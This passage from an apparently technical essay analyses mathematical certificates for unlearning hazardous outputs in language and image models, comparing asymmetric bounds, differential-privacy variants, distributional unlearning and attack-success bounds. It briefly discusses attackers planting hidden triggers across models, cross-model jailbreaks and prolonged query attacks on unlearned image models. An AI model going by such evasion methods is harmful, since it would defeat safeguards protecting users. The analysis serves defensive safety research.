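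The method also depends on the models having different faults. To defeat it with a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than m − s models. But Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, and consensus sampling offers little protection against those. It is also weak against widely published hazards. If every developer trains on web pages that describe a synthesis route, all the models may be able to reproduce it, and their agreement makes the algorithm more likely to return it.

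## Bounds that treat hazardous and ordinary outputs differently

A one-sided bound lets an update delete a rare hazard, but it also lets the update delete a rare useful warning. When the hazard is common, the bound also limits how much of the hazard's probability other responses can absorb. A certificate can avoid both problems by setting different limits for hazardous and ordinary responses, but the developer then has to specify which responses are hazardous.

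### Separate limits for hazards, refusals and ordinary answers

Suppose a developer divides the responses to a prompt into the hazardous set H, one fixed refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the remaining ordinary answers. The following certificate sets separate limits for each group. It is an illustration, not a published definition, although its parts have precedents.

- Q(E) ≤ e^(ε_up) P(E) for every set E that leaves out the refusal.
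- Q(E) ≥ e^(−ε_down) P(E) for every set E of ordinary answers.

The table shows a prompt that usually produces the hazard, and two ways to remove it.

| Response | Original model | Hazard's probability moved to the refusal | Hazard deleted and the rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous answers | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Other benign answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Moving the hazardous outputs' probability to the refusal satisfies the certificate with ε_up = ε_down = 0, because the benign answers keep exactly the probability they had. If the upper bound also covered the refusal, removing a hazard this common would require an ε of at least 2.3, as under the plain one-sided bound. Rescaling the remaining outputs achieves that minimum, but it makes the other benign answers ten times as likely. Moving all the hazardous outputs' probability to the refusal would require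 ε = ln 19 ≈ 2.9.

The lower bound prevents the developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. Under the upper bound alone, a model that always refuses passes with ε_up = 0. Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling algorithm can abstain. They also exclude abstention from the set of outputs, so a system that always abstains gets the best possible robustness score. With ε_down = 0.1, the lower bound requires a model that originally gave ordinary answers to a prompt 99% of the time to still do so at least 89.6% of the time.

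The exemption should apply to one exact text. If it applied to everything a classifier labels a refusal, it could exempt a response that opens with an apology and then gives the synthesis route, leaving no limit on how likely the update could make that response. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose upper bound covers every response except the single output "Abstained". Even a fixed refusal can do harm, for instance when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach and gets the refusal instead of advice. The lower bound limits that harm because the useful advice must keep about 90% of its probability.

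Like the one-sided bound, this certificate does not require the hazard's probability to fall, so a developer who wants to certify unlearning must add a cap such as q ≤ 10⁻⁸.

### Hazards that the definition misses

The lower bound applies to whatever the developer has classed as ordinary. If the definition of H misses a share m of the hazard's probability, the missed responses keep their protection, and

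q ≥ e^(−ε_down) m p.

With p = 0.01 and m = 5%, the missed responses start with a total probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. At ε_down = 0.1, at least 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ must remain. The update can therefore reduce the real hazard by at most a factor of 22, even if it removes everything on the developer's list. A user would have an even chance of getting a hazardous response within about 1,530 attempts, compared with 69 before the update.

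Reducing q from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ with the same ε_down would require a definition that misses at most about one part in 9 million of the hazard's probability. Nobody could confirm such a low error rate by labelling responses by hand.

A filter also lets through the hazards it misses, but this certificate doesn't allow the update to suppress them. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget synthesis instructions written in English, and the model also loses the Portuguese versions, which the classifier had labelled ordinary chemistry. The model is safer, but it fails the certificate unless the developer restores the Portuguese instructions.

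Widening H reduces the share of hazardous output it misses, but ordinary answers inside it lose the protection of the lower bound. If H includes every detailed answer about nerve agents, an update could delete advice on treating someone exposed to one. A compromise is to apply the lower bound only to clearly ordinary answers and just the upper bound to doubtful ones. If nine-tenths of the hazardous output that H misses falls into the doubtful group, the floor in the example drops to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still far too high for a nerve-agent synthesis.

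Mistakes in defining H do not weaken the upper bound, which still covers hazards the developer failed to list. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues likewise covers every possible unsafe set, which they note avoids having to define safety comprehensively. It needs no such definition because it has no lower bound. Adding one for every set of responses would bring back the floor on every hazard's probability.

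A trusted safe model S could replace an explicit list. The developer could require Q(y) ≥ e^(−ε) × min{P(y), S(y)} for each response y, which protects a response only to the extent that both models would give it. If S produces hazardous responses with probability 10⁻⁹, this rule never forces the updated model to give them a higher total probability than that. But the rule would barely protect an excellent medical answer that the original model gives 60% of the time and the safe model gives once in 10,000 attempts. This rule is also a construction, and it works only as well as the safe model.

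### Privacy for sensitive records only

Privacy researchers developed asymmetric guarantees for datasets in which only some information needs protection. Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, use a policy that marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive. Let D be a dataset with a sensitive record, and let D′ be the same dataset with any other record in its place. For every such pair and every set of outputs E, an algorithm M must satisfy

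Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ E].

Ordinary differential privacy also requires the reverse inequality. Here, the reverse applies only if the replacement record is sensitive too.

One algorithm that meets this definition never releases a sensitive record and releases each non-sensitive one, unaltered, with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is about 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1. It withholds the other non-sensitive records to prevent what Doudalis and colleagues call an exclusion attack. In their example, a building's tracking system treats only the smokers' lounge as a sensitive location. If the system reports Bob's position everywhere else, Alice can infer from a missing report that he is in the lounge.

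The same percentages are the largest hazards that an update can erase under a one-sided upper bound, and for the same reason. Let P be the algorithm's output distribution when a record is non-sensitive, and Q its distribution when the record is sensitive. Under P, the record appears with probability 1 − e^(−ε). Under Q, it never appears, so the probability that it is absent rises from e^(−ε) to 1, the largest increase the bound permits.

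Privacy requires this limit on refusals because a refusal can reveal information about Bob. Hazardous knowledge usually doesn't involve a person like Bob, so exempting refusals from the limit weakens privacy little unless the unlearned material includes personal records.

One-sided differential privacy labels an algorithm's input records, whereas the construction above labels its responses. *Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Distribution Estimation* (2018) labels both inputs and outputs, in a setting where people randomise their own data before sharing it. Sensitive data can produce only "protected" outputs, while each "invertible" output reveals the non-sensitive value that produced it. *Fundamental Limit of Discrete Distribution Estimation under Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2025) establishes how accurately an analyst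 can estimate a population's distribution under this rule.

### When one kind of error must be very rare

*Asymmetric Differential Privacy* starts from a problem that is mathematically the same as deep suppression. A health agency wants to publish whether a location is safe, meaning that few infected people have visited it. Calling a dangerous place safe could spread the disease, whereas the opposite error is tolerable.

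Let β be the lowest acceptable probability of saying "safe" when that is true, and α the highest acceptable probability of saying it when it is false. If two datasets with different true answers differ in k people's records, ordinary differential privacy allows the probability of "safe" to differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). The agency therefore needs

ε > ln(β/α) / k.

For k = 1, α = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1/2, the paper prints a minimum ε of 8.4, but ln 5,000 is about 8.52. A two-sided bound needs the same ε, ln 5,000, to allow an update that reduces a hazard's probability from 0.5 to 10⁻⁴. If false assurances must never happen, α is zero and no finite ε is enough, just as no finite ε allows an update to delete a hazard completely.

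The slack δ helps only if it is large. For α = 0, β = 1/2, ε = 1 and k = 3, the paper's formula gives a minimum δ of 0.045, although the value printed in the text is 0.12. Either value is far too large for a privacy guarantee.

The paper solves this by treating the fact that someone did not visit a location as non-sensitive. The agency can then add random noise that only increases the count of infected visitors. If the noisy count is below the threshold, the true count must be too, so "safe" is always correct. With k = 1 and β = 1/2, this requires ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is also the smallest ε that lets a one-sided bound delete a hazard with p = 0.5.

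In a test on the movements of 10,338 people in Tokyo, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, ordinary differential privacy correctly identified only 4 of 5,343 safe locations, whereas the asymmetric method identified many. However, the asymmetric method may let an observer learn that a particular person stayed away from a location.

One-directional noise works only when a change in the data can move the answer in just one direction. *Differentially Private Distance Query with Asymmetric Noise* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies such noise to social networks, where adding a connection can shorten the distance between two people but never lengthen it.

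### Separate targets for removal and preservation

Distributional unlearning sets separate requirements for unwanted and useful training data, as in the work of Pandey and Kulkarni. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, state the requirements as KL divergences. Let F be the distribution to forget, K the distribution to keep and D the distribution of the data left after deletion. They require

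KL(F‖D) ≥ a and KL(K‖D) ≤ b.

The first condition sets a minimum distance from the unwanted data, and the second sets a maximum distance from the useful data. For Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the trade-off can be calculated exactly. If d = KL(F‖K), then D can equal K for any removal target a up to d, so b can be 0. Above d, the smallest possible b is (√a − √d)². For example, when d = 4, a removal target of 9 requires b to be at least 1.

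KL(F‖D) can be large even when most of the unwanted material remains. It is infinite if the edited data exclude 1% of the unwanted distribution and keep the other 99%. A safety certificate needs an upper limit on the probability of hazardous outputs, which a minimum average distance from hazardous data does not provide.

Allouah and colleagues do prove that if training on the edited data finds the best predictor for *D*, the predictor's average log loss on the unwanted domain exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least *a* minus the divergence between the inputs alone. If the unwanted and edited data contain different questions, but any given question would be answered the same way in both, the difference between the questions accounts for all of *a*. The theorem then does not guarantee that the model answers the unwanted questions any worse.

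Their selection method deletes the unwanted examples that differ most from the useful data. The table shows the share of unwanted examples it had to delete to halve a measure of how much of the unwanted domain remained.

| Data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar distributions | 65% | 18% |
| Synthetic, dissimilar distributions | 65% | 50% |
| Toxic comments | 100% | 85% |
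| Spam messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

Selective deletion is more efficient, but halving a classifier's ability to recognise toxic comments is a long way from deep suppression.

In *Learning What to Forget*, Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to language models' internal representations of text, which are unlikely to be Gaussian. They train a classifier to distinguish unwanted from useful data and use its score to estimate ln[F(x)/K(x)] for each example x. They prove that deleting the examples with the highest true ratios gives both the most removal and the best preservation for a given amount of deletion. The method chooses data for retraining or a later unlearning step but doesn't certify the resulting model.

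### Absolute limits on each hazardous response

A certificate can also cap the probability of hazardous outputs directly, without comparing the updated model with the original. Emde and colleagues do this for chatbots that should stay within one subject, such as health advice. Their system, VALID, adapts the CP-k filter of Vyas and colleagues. It draws responses from a general language model L and checks them against a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. Unlike the safe models in CP-k, G scores a response y without seeing the prompt. The allowed ratio of L's probability for y to G's also grows with length, to 2^(kN) for a response of N tokens, where k is a chosen number of bits per token. After T rejections, the system returns "Abstained".

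In any round, the probability of drawing and returning y is at most 2^(kN) G(y). Over T rounds, it is at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

Because G never sees the prompt, this limit holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has designed to defeat the safety training.

In an example from the paper, L gives each token a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the text is on the right subject and 0.01 otherwise. The ratios of L to G are 1 bit and 3.3 bits per token, so k = 2 would separate the two kinds of text. For a 50-token response on the wrong subject, the limit on its probability with one round would be about 10⁻⁷⁰.

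But that limit applies to one exact text. For the set H of all hazardous 50-token responses, the same argument limits the total probability to about 10³⁰ × G(H), which is informative only if G(H), the guide's total probability for H, is below 10⁻³⁰. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the limits over every forbidden response, so they report the highest limit among a finite set of examples.

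They suggest that a service handling ten requests a second could aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per forbidden response if it can tolerate one such response a year. This calculation holds for a single text, but a million wordings of the same instructions, each with probability 10⁻⁹, would have a total probability of 10⁻³. Ten requests a second for those instructions would then produce them about once every 100 seconds. The certificate also has no lower bound for ordinary answers, and it gives little protection against hazards within the permitted subject, such as a medical chatbot's advice on a lethal dose.

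### An absolute limit for image models

In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) bound the total probability that an image model produces an unwanted concept, such as violence or a celebrity's face. They wanted a bound because the success rate of attacks depends on how long the attacker searches. For one unlearned model, it rose from 0% with 100 queries to 65% with 10,000.

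The method converts prompts about the concept into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the image generator takes as input. It then shifts each embedding in a direction associated with the concept, to imitate an attacker's variations. One classifier checks whether the shifted embedding still expresses the concept. If it does, the generator makes an image from it, and a second classifier checks the image for the concept.

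The certificate adds together the failure rates of both stages, the classifiers' error rates, and margins for sampling error. If the first classifier no longer finds the concept in a shifted embedding, the method conservatively counts that attempt as a possible leak. The terms for violence in images from SDXL-Turbo, before any unlearning, were as follows.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Shifted embeddings that the first classifier did not recognise | 0.268 |
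| Images in which the second classifier found violence | 0.158 |
| First classifier's error rate | 0.134 |
| Second classifier's error rate | 0.137 |
| Sampling margins | 0.040 |
| Upper bound | 0.737 |

With 99% confidence, the unmodified model therefore produces violent images at most 73.7% of the time under this procedure. Only 15.8 percentage points of that bound come from violence detected in images. If the other terms stayed the same, a model that never produced a violent image would still have a bound of 57.9%.

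Mansi and colleagues report much lower bounds for some unlearned models, including an average of 16.8% over hate, sexual content and violence for one method on SDXL-Turbo. A 57.9% bound for violence would by itself bring that average to at least 19.3%, so either some terms were smaller in those tests or the reported figures omit some of them.

The sampling margins also depend on what counts as an independent example. The violence example used about 138,000 shifted embeddings, but they came from only 714 prompts. The first-stage margin of 0.005 is appropriate for further variations of those prompts. For new prompts of the same kind, the standard calculation with 714 independent examples gives a margin of about 0.07.

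The bound is also an average over shifted embeddings. If 1% of them always produced the concept and the rest never did, the true probability would be 1%, but an attacker who found one of that 1% would succeed every time. Mansi and colleagues compared their bounds with three attack methods in 36 combinations of image model, unlearning method and type of concept. In four of these, an attack's success rate exceeded the certified bound. The largest difference was for artistic styles, where the attack succeeded 50.2% of the time and the bound was 42.7%. They attribute such cases to barely coherent prompts that their chosen direction may miss.

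This kind of certificate cannot yet confirm deep suppression. Even with perfect classifiers and no observed failures, the sampling margins keep the bound at 4% or more. By the same formula, reducing the first-stage margin alone to 10⁻⁶ would take about 3.5 trillion samples, and the classifiers would need comparably low error rates.

The limit also applies only to the named concept. An update could receive the same certificate if it removed violence but made another dangerous kind of image ten times as common, or if it ruined the model's ordinary images. An upper ratio limit on everything except refusals would rule out that increase, and a lower limit on ordinary images would rule out the damage to them.
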